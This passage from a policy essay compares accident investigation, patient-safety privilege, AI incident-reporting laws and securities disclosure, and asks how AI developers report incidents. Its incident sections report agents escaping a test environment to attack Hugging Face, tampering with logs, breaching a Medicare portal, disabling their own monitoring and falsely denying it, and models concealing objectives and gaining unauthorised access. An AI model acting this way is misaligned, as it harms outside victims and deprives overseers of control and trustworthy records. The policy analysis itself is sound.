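2. A public file, called the docket, holds the factual evidence, including laboratory reports and transcripts of interviews.
3. A final report contains the board's analysis, the probable cause and most of its recommendations. The board tries to finish within 12 to 24 months, as NTSB's *The Investigative Process* explains.

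The board can issue urgent recommendations at any point, so airlines can fix a dangerous part before anyone has established why it failed. It does not decide who was to blame, and under the Code of Federal Regulations its investigations are not held to determine anyone's rights or liabilities.

Companies help with the investigation because they know their own aircraft, but the board controls what becomes public. A company that releases information without permission risks losing its place in the investigation. Companies can propose their own findings, which go into the docket under the Code of Federal Regulations. If AI incidents were investigated this way, a developer could argue that its training was not to blame, and readers would see the argument alongside the evidence and know that it came from the developer.

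The U.S. Code also bars people from using any part of the NTSB's final accident report in a civil suit for damages over a matter the report mentions. The public can read the board's opinion about the cause, but an injured passenger who sues has to prove the cause with other evidence. The *Definitions* in the Code of Federal Regulations distinguish this report from the investigators' "factual accident report," which courts can admit.

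The distinction fails when the board puts everything in one document. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Technology* (2022), a party relied on a passage in an NTSB report stating that signs of a failing bond in a fitting had appeared early enough for the required inspections to catch them. According to Schnader's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*, the court excluded the report because it included the probable cause, and found that the passage went beyond fact. The passage drew a conclusion about the inspections and came close to blaming whoever did them. Schnader complained that combining facts with the probable cause keeps litigants from using useful facts.

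Railroads are a closer comparison to AI developers because they have to report their own accidents. The U.S. Code section *Reports not evidence in civil actions for damages* bars the use of any part of such a report in a damages suit over the matters it mentions. The section was still in force in August 2026. It doesn't restrict the use of other evidence, such as the track, the signals or the train's own records.

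Publishing analyses of AI incidents while limiting their use in court would have a large advantage over keeping them secret, because other developers could learn from the hospital incident before their own agents did the same thing. The company would also have less reason to let its lawyers weaken the analysis, a problem the cybersecurity interviews suggest is real. But the limit would not protect the company from bad publicity, and the patients' lawyers could still use the report to work out which witnesses and records to ask for.

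The limit also disadvantages injured people, who may not be able to afford an expert to repeat the analysis. A narrower version would cover only the sections on causes and planned changes. The developer would describe the event in a separate document that courts could admit, which would avoid the problem in *Olympic Air*.

### Medical records and the analysis of mistakes

Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, U.S. hospitals can voluntarily send information about mistakes to patient safety organisations, which look for patterns across many hospitals. The Act protects material that a hospital prepares and sends for this purpose, such as an analysis of a mistake's root cause, along with the deliberations behind it. With few exceptions, nobody can obtain this material through a subpoena or freedom-of-information request, or use it in a civil case. A judge can allow its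 use in a criminal case after reading it privately and finding that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

The protection does not cover a patient's medical record, billing information or other original records. If a nurse gives the wrong dose, the family can still get the chart, but not the analysis the hospital prepared for the safety organisation.

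The same information can be protected or unprotected depending on why someone wrote it down. *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* (2016), guidance from the US health department (HHS), gives the example of a list of staff present at an incident. The list is unprotected if the hospital made it to check staffing levels, but could be protected if the hospital made it only for the safety organisation. Even then, the people on the list could still testify about what they saw.

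The department described two ways in which some hospitals appeared to exploit this rule. Some kept legally required records only inside the protected system, then refused to disclose them. Others made the required record elsewhere, copied it into the protected system, destroyed the original and claimed that the surviving copy was confidential. The department answered that a record made to meet a legal requirement is not protected, wherever the hospital keeps it. If the original disappears while the hospital still has to keep it, the copy loses its protection. Hospitals should therefore keep required records and protected records in separate places.

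Florida's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017). According to the National Law Review, the court held that the federal law did not make reports of harmful incidents secret, because state law required hospitals to keep them and the state constitution gave patients a right to see them. Parks warned in *Court rules patient-safety info subject to litigation discovery*, an American Medical Association article, that using such information in malpractice cases can stifle sharing.

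An agent's logs are like a patient's chart, so a law could require developers to keep them, along with a timeline of each incident, and protect only a separate analysis of the cause. Copying the hospital system in full would go too far, because it generally stops even regulators from demanding the protected analysis. A regulator deciding whether to let the hospital agent run again would need to know why it misbehaved.

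### What AI incident laws require

California's SB 53 covers only some layers of an incident. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's reporting form has to include four items:

| Required item | Fact or judgment |
|---|---|
| The date of the incident | Fact, once staff agree when a long incident began |
| The reasons the incident qualifies as critical | Judgment applied to facts |
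| A short, plain statement describing the incident | Mostly fact, though the writer chooses what to include |
| Whether it was associated with internal use of the model | Fact |

The items don't include the cause, the person at fault or the planned fix. A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's emergency services office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Fifteen days is close to the NTSB's two weeks for a preliminary report, so it should be long enough for a plain statement of events.

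The reasons an incident qualifies are harder to settle in that time. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Engineers could agree on everything in the logs and still disagree about whether the risk had materially increased.

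A developer that decides an incident does not qualify files no report, so the state doesn't learn the facts it would need to check that decision. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring a report whenever something easier to verify happens, such as an AI agent entering an outsider's computer system without permission. The developer could then add its opinion about how serious the incident was.

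A developer may also hesitate to explain why an incident qualifies, because the explanation looks like an admission. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests but, unlike the railroad rule, doesn't keep them out of damages suits. From 2027, the state will publish a yearly summary that combines incidents and removes names. This protects companies well, but other developers may learn little from a summary that leaves out how each incident unfolded.

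New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In that time, a developer can give dates, name the model and describe known harm, but can rarely establish a cause. A rushed explanation could mislead the regulator, especially if the developer later feels obliged to defend it.

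The European Union more clearly separates reporting an incident from explaining its cause. Its AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can choose to sign, sets the timetable. The first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It covers the dates, the harm, the model involved, the chain of events and the company's response. The root-cause analysis can come later. Developers update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

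Even the European first report contains some judgment, since describing a "chain of events" means linking one event to the next. But the timetable gives a developer time to investigate before it must provide an explanation. In California, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one but does not have to, so the state could be left with an early mistake. Companies with shareholders can have a separate duty to tell investors about cyberattacks.

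### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

Several incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show how much public knowledge depends on when a developer decides to report. In July, agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Sparke Helmore, an Australian law firm, the attack took place in the week of 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI reported it on 21 July, eight days after that week ended. About five weeks later, on 26 August, the company and outside researchers published detailed technical reports, though Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that some matters remained undisclosed.

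When OpenAI discovered the attack also matters. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cited people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after the threat was contained. Deadlines that run from discovery, like California's, give a developer with poor monitoring more time to report. California's form requires the date of the incident but not of its discovery. With both dates, a regulator could see how long the developer took to notice the incident.

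OpenAI was slower to disclose an earlier incident, in which its agents wrote to a long-dormant German software wiki. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts and rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged the incident the day after the researchers published their findings, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks.

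In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had considered the incident similar to examples of misalignment it had already shared, and that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The lack of a standard is a fair point, but it doesn't explain why the company couldn't publish the bare events. An outsider who saw the number of posts might have disagreed that the incident was like the others.

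A delay in reporting can matter most to the people whose systems an agent enters. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". To start checking its own records, the government needed the date, the name of the portal and a description of what the agent had done, but not a theory of the agent's motives.

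By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). These reports give outsiders far more to study than a yearly summary would, but many came months after the events. When an agent misbehaves but nobody is hurt, California's law normally requires a report only if the agent deceived its developer and materially increased catastrophic risk. Much of what OpenAI published may therefore be information that no incident law would have required it to disclose.

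Four days later, OpenAI described two more cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. When the cause is unknown, an early report should do the same: state what the agents did and present any explanation as only a possibility. If the law had required a cause before publication, OpenAI would have had to stay silent or present a guess as a finding.

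Many published accounts give too little information even about events. METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* notes that public material is often so limited that an incident is hard to grade or interpret.

### An outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

Of these cases, METR's work on the Hugging Face attack comes closest to an independent accident investigation. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, its chief scientist and two METR employees spent six days at OpenAI's premises. METR took no payment for the assessment.

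The investigators studied what the agents did and how they reasoned and cooperated, which covers the event and part of its cause. They did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* had the wider aims of reconstructing the agents' activity, understanding why safeguards had failed and preventing a recurrence. Neither inquiry aimed to decide whether anyone at the company was at fault.

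An outside investigator can be useful even for establishing what happened, which seems the most factual layer of a report. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that agents had tried to tamper with logs. Unlike an aircraft, an AI agent may alter the records of its own behaviour, so regulators can't assume that a timeline is accurate just because a developer drew it up from logs. Someone may have to compare the logs with records that the agent could not reach, such as those of the company it attacked.

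METR had much less freedom than the NTSB. OpenAI chose which week counted as the incident, and the investigators mostly kept to that week, leaving out earlier incidents in training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also redact the findings, although METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

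METR has since called for developers to track incidents systematically and for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants them to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. That access would help them test a suspected cause instead of inferring it from what the agents wrote. It would also expose some of a developer's most valuable commercial secrets, so they would need strict confidentiality rules even if every employee spoke freely.

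## How securities law treats facts, opinions and plans

US securities law already makes companies publish unwelcome facts. Before a company sells shares to the public, it must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describing its business and risks, and it must keep reporting afterwards. Investors can sue if these documents mislead them. A company can keep its lawyers' advice private, but it has no general privilege for debate among its managers. Judges first ask whether the information is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor, whereas with government records they first separate advice from decisions.

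### How likely and how large

The definition of a material fact comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), in which a shareholder complained that two companies planning to combine had left facts out of a document asking for shareholders' votes. The Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. Such a fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. The lower court had counted any fact that a shareholder "might" consider important. Justice Marshall feared that, under that standard, managers would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

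Materiality is harder to judge for events that may never happen. In 1976 Combustion Engineering began talking to a smaller company, Basic, about a merger. Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating, then announced the merger in December 1978. Shareholders who had sold before the announcement sued. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company.

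Suppose a listed AI developer is worth $100 billion. Its staff see a 5% chance that a safety test will force the company to pause its next model, and they expect a pause to cut the company's value by 10%, or $10 billion. The expected loss is 5% of $10 billion, or $500 million, which is 0.5% of the company's value. Share prices often move that much in a day for no obvious reason, so the risk may seem too small to disclose.

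But the Court told judges to balance probability and magnitude, not to multiply them and compare the product with a fixed limit. A 50% chance of a 1% loss has the same expected cost, yet many investors would worry more about the less likely 10% loss, especially if they had borrowed to buy the shares. The suspected fault may also affect every model the company plans to build, in which case the pause would be only part of the damage. The estimate can also change quickly. A bad second test might raise the chance of a pause to 40% and the expected loss to 4%. However, investors may already assume that every developer faces a small risk of delay, in which case the news would barely alter the total mix of information.

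The Court has also held that evidence can be material without being statistically significant. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the maker of a cold remedy had received reports that some users lost their sense of smell. The company argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant and so could not be material. The justices unanimously disagreed, because doctors and regulators often act on such evidence, and investors know it. By the same reasoning, a developer could not dismiss a biology score of 62% merely because its confidence interval extends below a 60% threshold.

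*Basic* matters for internal debate because merger talks are also preliminary, private and full of changing opinions. The company wanted a rule that talks become material only once the two sides agree on a price and structure, partly to keep negotiations secret. The Court replied that the need for secrecy is irrelevant to whether investors would find the information important. Judges could estimate the probability of a merger from board resolutions, instructions to bankers and negotiations between senior people. For a safety pause, the equivalent evidence would include the advisory group's recommendation and any order to stop preparing for the launch. An agency could withhold such records under the Freedom of Information Act because they came before a decision, but in a securities case they help to show how likely the decision was.

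### Silence and half-truths

A company does not have to publish a fact just because it is material. Basic could have answered every question about a merger with "no comment", but it denied the talks and was sued over the denials.

The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored high-sulphur fuel oil, and a United Nations agency had adopted a rule that would sharply limit the sulphur in ships' fuel. Macquarie did not discuss the rule's likely effect with investors. When it later announced that customers were renting less storage, its shares fell by about 41%. Investors sued under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main rule against fraud, arguing that another regulation had required Macquarie to disclose the trend. The justices unanimously held that the part of Rule 10b-5 the investors relied on prohibits half-truths, which are statements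 made misleading by what they omit, but not pure silence, even if a company had a duty to speak.

Under these cases, a developer does not have to publish the biologist's memo advising a delay merely because an investor would like to read it. But if it tells investors that nobody on its staff saw a reason for delay, the memo proves that statement false. If the developer stays silent, executives who know something material may not trade its shares until the public knows it too.

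A company has less freedom to stay silent in a prospectus. SEC rules require it to describe certain subjects, including the main risks of buying the shares. Section 11 of the Securities Act lets investors sue if the company left out material facts it had to include, without proving that it intended to deceive anyone. *Macquarie* did not change this liability, and the SEC can still bring its own cases.

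### When an honest opinion misleads

Companies cannot avoid liability by phrasing every statement as an opinion. In *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), directors of a bank urged its minority shareholders to accept $42 a share in a merger, calling the price "high" and "fair". The Supreme Court held that a stated reason can be false either because the directors did not believe it or because it was wrong about the price. A hidden motive alone is not enough for liability, so investors must also show that the statement misled them about its subject.

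A developer might announce that it released a model because tests had shown it to be safe, when its real reason was to launch before a rival. If the tests had not shown the model to be safe, the statement would be false about both the company's reason and the test results. If they had, the undisclosed motive alone would not be enough for liability. Justice Souter observed that directors' reasons are usually a matter of corporate record, so investors can check the public explanation against minutes and memos. The company's private deliberations then become evidence, which may make staff more careful about what they write.

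*Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) is more useful for safety claims because it covers sincerely held opinions. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing-home residents, stated in its prospectus that it believed its contracts complied with the law. After the government accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers, investors sued under section 11. Justice Kagan wrote that an honest opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But it can mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume.

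In Kagan's examples, a company that calls its conduct lawful may mislead investors if it has not consulted a lawyer, has ignored its lawyers' contrary advice, or knows that the government disagrees. But investors understand that an opinion can rest on conflicting evidence, so a company need not mention that one junior lawyer had doubts if six senior colleagues approved.

Suppose that a developer writes in its prospectus, "We believe the model's risk is low." Whether the sentence misleads would depend on what the company left out:

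| Omitted fact | Would the sentence probably mislead? |
|---|---|
| Nobody had tested the model for the danger | Yes; investors would expect some inquiry |
| Testers had never tried to defeat the safeguards | Perhaps; it depends on what investors know about normal testing |
| A government tester had warned that the risk was high | Probably, if the warning concerned the same model and danger |
| One junior engineer out of seven reviewers had doubts | Probably not |
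| Two of five experts disagreed, and staff advised a delay | Uncertain; the disagreement is much closer |
| The company's leaders thought the risk was high | Yes, at least if the risk really was high |

The company could reduce its risk of liability by explaining the basis for its opinion or admitting how tentative it is. It might write that it ran one automated test, did not attack the safeguards, and reached its conclusion over the objections of two experts. Investors would then know how much weight to give the word "low", and the company would not have to publish the experts' memos or names. This method deals with mixed statements better than the other methods considered so far for separating facts from deliberation, because a judge can ask what "low" implies about the work behind it without deciding whether it is a fact.

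But the method has gaps. Kagan warned that investors must identify particular facts about the company's inquiry or knowledge, which is difficult when only the company has them. Courts also dismiss many lawsuits over vague praise, such as "safety is our highest priority", because no reasonable investor would rely on it. A developer can therefore lower its legal risk by making its safety statements less informative. California's frontier AI law separately bans misleading safety statements, and that ban does not depend on investors.

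### Forecasts and plans

In 1995, Congress created a safe harbour that protects a listed company's forecasts, and its managers' plans and objectives, from private lawsuits if the company labels them as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without the warnings, investors must prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. A developer that told its shareholders it expected to finish its safety tests by March would not be liable merely because the tests took until May.

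The safe harbour does not protect statements of present fact. If the developer knows that the tests have failed, it can't make up for leaving that out by warning that tests "may" fail. In a 2023 case against Facebook, the Ninth Circuit let investors pursue a similar claim. Facebook had warned that misuse of its users' data could harm the business, although it allegedly knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had already misused some. The Supreme Court agreed to review the case, then dismissed the appeal in 2024 without deciding the question.

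Congress also excluded initial public offerings, in which a company sells shares to the public for the first time, so a developer's forecasts have less protection in such an offering. Judges can still find that specific warnings kept a forecast from misleading anyone. The exclusion makes sense because investors know least about a company when it first sells shares, but it may discourage the company from publishing useful predictions about future models.

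### Reporting a cyberattack

The SEC's method for cyberattacks is closer to a list of facts. Listed companies use Form 8-K to announce important events between their regular reports, and in 2023 the SEC added Item 1.05 to the form for material cybersecurity incidents. Banking associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to rescind the item, so anyone relying on the 2023 text should check that it is still in effect.

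That text requires the company to describe the material aspects of an incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or reasonably likely material impact on the company. The company does not have to publish technical details of its response, its systems or possible weaknesses if doing so would impede its response or repairs. If thieves copied a developer's newest model, the developer might report that one model was stolen in March and that it expected to lose sales. It could leave out which flaw the thieves had used until it had fixed that flaw.

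This division protects security rather than frank internal discussion. The item does not require companies to say who was at fault or what staff recommended, so the SEC did not need to write an exception for internal advice. If a company doesn't yet know the impact, it must say so and amend the filing once it does. The US attorney general can delay publication if it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, but the company cannot make that decision itself.

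The weakest part of the SEC's incident disclosure rule is the deadline. A company must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, not of discovering it. The SEC requires that decision "without unreasonable delay", which is open to interpretation. AI incident laws that count from discovery give a developer less control over the deadline.

Item 1.05 would also miss many incidents involving AI agents, because it covers only unauthorised events that endanger the company's own information systems or the data in them. When the imagined agent copied a hospital's records, the hospital suffered a cybersecurity incident, but the developer's systems and data may have been safe. The developer might then not have to file anything under the item, though the hospital's owner might have to if it has listed shares and the loss is material.

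### Anthropic's prospectus

These rules applied to a frontier developer when Anthropic sold shares in November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing to the SEC. *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) explains that a company must publish its filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. The SEC normally publishes its staff's comments and the company's replies too, but only after the filing has taken effect. These exchanges are mostly private only during the review, so frank discussion is protected for less time than in bank supervision, where examiners' exchanges with banks can stay secret indefinitely.

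The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October. Its risk factors ran to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned that its models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

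Some of the disclosures were specific facts about tests. Four models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One model found a password, used it to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and reached an individual's personal information. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) adds that a misconfigured test had left the models connected to the internet and the unauthorised sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic then suspended some cybersecurity evaluations.

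Anthropic also stated that it had found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. This is a fact about what Anthropic's search found, so its value depends on how thorough the search was. The absence of a motive is also harder to verify than the log entries. Under *Omnicare*'s reasoning, an investor could reasonably assume that staff had examined the models' records before Anthropic made the statement.

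According to Radar Digital, the prospectus also discloses that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a frontier model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, without naming the model or giving the dates. Investors could learn that security work can delay revenue, but a rival would learn little about Anthropic's schedule. The disclosure does not prove that the delay was material, because cautious companies often disclose more than the law requires.

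Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the passage about this threshold. In October, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In an amendment on 2 November, it added that it had failed to identify one in the past. The second version is more informative because investors learn from it that the risk is not hypothetical, which also mattered in the Facebook case.

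*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned in the November version that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later, Anthropic announced in a second amendment that it had determined that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The day before this announcement, Anthropic had stated in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the research is heading.

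Anthropic partly followed the guidance in *Omnicare* by telling readers that the determination rested on expectations. But in the filing it did not identify the future models, or say how much acceleration it expected or when. An investor could therefore know Anthropic's conclusion and the kind of evidence behind it, but could not check the forecast. Zinner notes that Anthropic had also redacted forecasts from its risk report to remove information that could speed up other developers, a reason that concerns commercial value or danger rather than candour.

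Still, the filing disclosed an important safety judgment that the public might not otherwise have learned of so soon. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A company preparing to sell shares has to keep its prospectus accurate until the sale, so it cannot wait for its next scheduled safety report to disclose a material change.

Readers disagreed about how candid the whole document was. Mills called it an unusually candid warning, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment problems as mostly ordinary, and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Length is poor evidence of candour here, because every added warning also helps defend the company in a later lawsuit. The specific incidents and the changes between versions are better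 evidence, because a generic warning could not have included them.

Anthropic still warned in its third amendment, *S-1/A-3*, that its prospectus was incomplete and might change. Filings made after the sale can be much narrower. Rao's *SEC Form 4* (2026), for example, reports share sales by the chief financial officer on 27 November. The form covers only insiders' holdings and trades, so it has no place for safety information. Anthropic's next full account of risk to investors should come in its annual report for 2026, unless something happens that it must announce sooner.

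### Harm that investors do not bear

Securities law protects people who buy and sell shares, so harm to anyone else is material only if it affects the company. An accident that badly injured ten people and cost a trillion-dollar developer $100 million would reduce the company's value by 0.01%. It might still be material if it led to a ban or drove customers away.

The largest harms are undercounted as well. A disaster that costs the world $2 trillion and one that costs $20 trillion could each make a company's shares worthless, and shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so the two may look the same to them. Anthropic warned that no single insurer could cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that the whole insurance industry might not be able to either. For an investor, that is a warning about the company's solvency, but it also means that nobody may be able to compensate the people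 harmed.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, argues that AI needs a second prospectus addressed to the public. That prospectus could adapt securities law's definition of materiality, so that a fact is material if a reasonable person exposed to the danger would consider it important. The probability and size of the harm would still matter, but the harm would be measured in deaths or injuries instead of share value. A 5% chance that a safeguard fails could then be material even if the failure would cost the company nothing.

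Anthropic has some obligations of this kind because it is a public benefit corporation. It told investors that it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. It also publishes an annual report for the public. In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), its president, Daniela Amodei, wrote that the company owes the public "an honest accounting of our work". But Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue over the balancing duty, so a patient whose records an agent had copied could not use that duty to demand the facts. A developer that never sells shares to the public does not have to file a prospectus.

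## What developers publish and redact in model cards and risk reports

Frontier developers published safety documents for years before Anthropic had to write a prospectus. These documents show which facts and judgments a company will disclose voluntarily. In November 2026, an outside evaluator described in unusual detail what one company had withheld.

### From model cards to risk reports

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. Developers would explain in a page or two what a machine-learning model was for, how they had tested it and how well it worked for different groups of people. A sample card for a program that detected smiles in photographs gave separate error rates by age and gender. The cards would consist almost entirely of facts, but developers could leave out details of their training data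 if the data were proprietary.

System cards came later and covered a whole product, including its safeguards. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 described tests by outside experts and quoted dangerous answers from an early version. In the accompanying technical report, OpenAI withheld the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety. Developers still tend to reveal much more about what a model does than about how they made it.

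Risk reports came later still. Anthropic published a pilot report on sabotage in 2025 and has since issued broader reports periodically. The edition published on 14 August 2026 covers events up to 15 July. In it, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low. It also admitted that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on 133 million conversations with contractors. The Next Web reported that this gap lasted eleven months.

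Anthropic also gave scores for Model 2, which it uses only inside the company. On an index of general ability, Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead of Claude Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well models could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Mowshowitz guessed that the index understated Model 2's ability, a judgment he could make only because Anthropic had published both results.

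Developers also volunteer some of their reasoning. OpenAI, for example, promises to publish its final reasons for each release, subject to redaction. A company that already publishes its reasons can't easily argue that a law requiring it to do so would ruin its internal discussions, though for now OpenAI decides how much detail to give.

### METR's earlier reviews

Since the pilot, Anthropic has shown METR some of the material behind its risk reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, so the reviewers could see exactly what the public version would leave out.

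Anthropic revised its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, while METR was reviewing it. METR reviewed both the version of 11 February 2026 and a later draft it received on 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the draft. It published both reviews, with an appendix on how they differed. If it had published only the second review, readers would not have known what METR thought of the original version.

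In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the conclusion about automated research in its February risk report. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it.

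METR had no specific redactions to comment on in that section, but it noted that Anthropic's argument depended substantially on private evidence, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey. A company can withhold most of its evidence by summarising it instead of redacting it. Readers may be less likely to notice, because a redaction shows where text is missing and a summary doesn't.

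### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR studied research speed again, this time with much better access. It placed a small team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

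Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and conversations, and neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models. Anthropic did tell METR when staff first got access to those models. Outsiders normally see only public releases, so they can't tell how long a model has been helping to build its successor.

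METR published its findings on 5 November. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applied to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR stressed the uncertainty and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR's estimate varied with its assumptions:

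| Method | Speed since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the old speed, Anthropic would make almost two years' worth of earlier progress in one year, and at 1.1 times, about thirteen months' worth. The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it accounts for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models. The figure is lower with all developers included, which METR said may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

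METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result.

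### The evidence METR could not publish

METR had seen much stronger evidence than emoji votes, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

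METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its own findings depended significantly on the missing information. Otherwise, readers might have thought the published report was complete, or known about the redactions but been unable to tell whether Anthropic had deleted a few minor details or the main evidence.

METR used these rights to publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence it could not describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. In its report on four companies that spring, METR could say that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. This time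 it acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal.

One calculation shows what readers lost. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she tried to work out how much AI must be helping each researcher:

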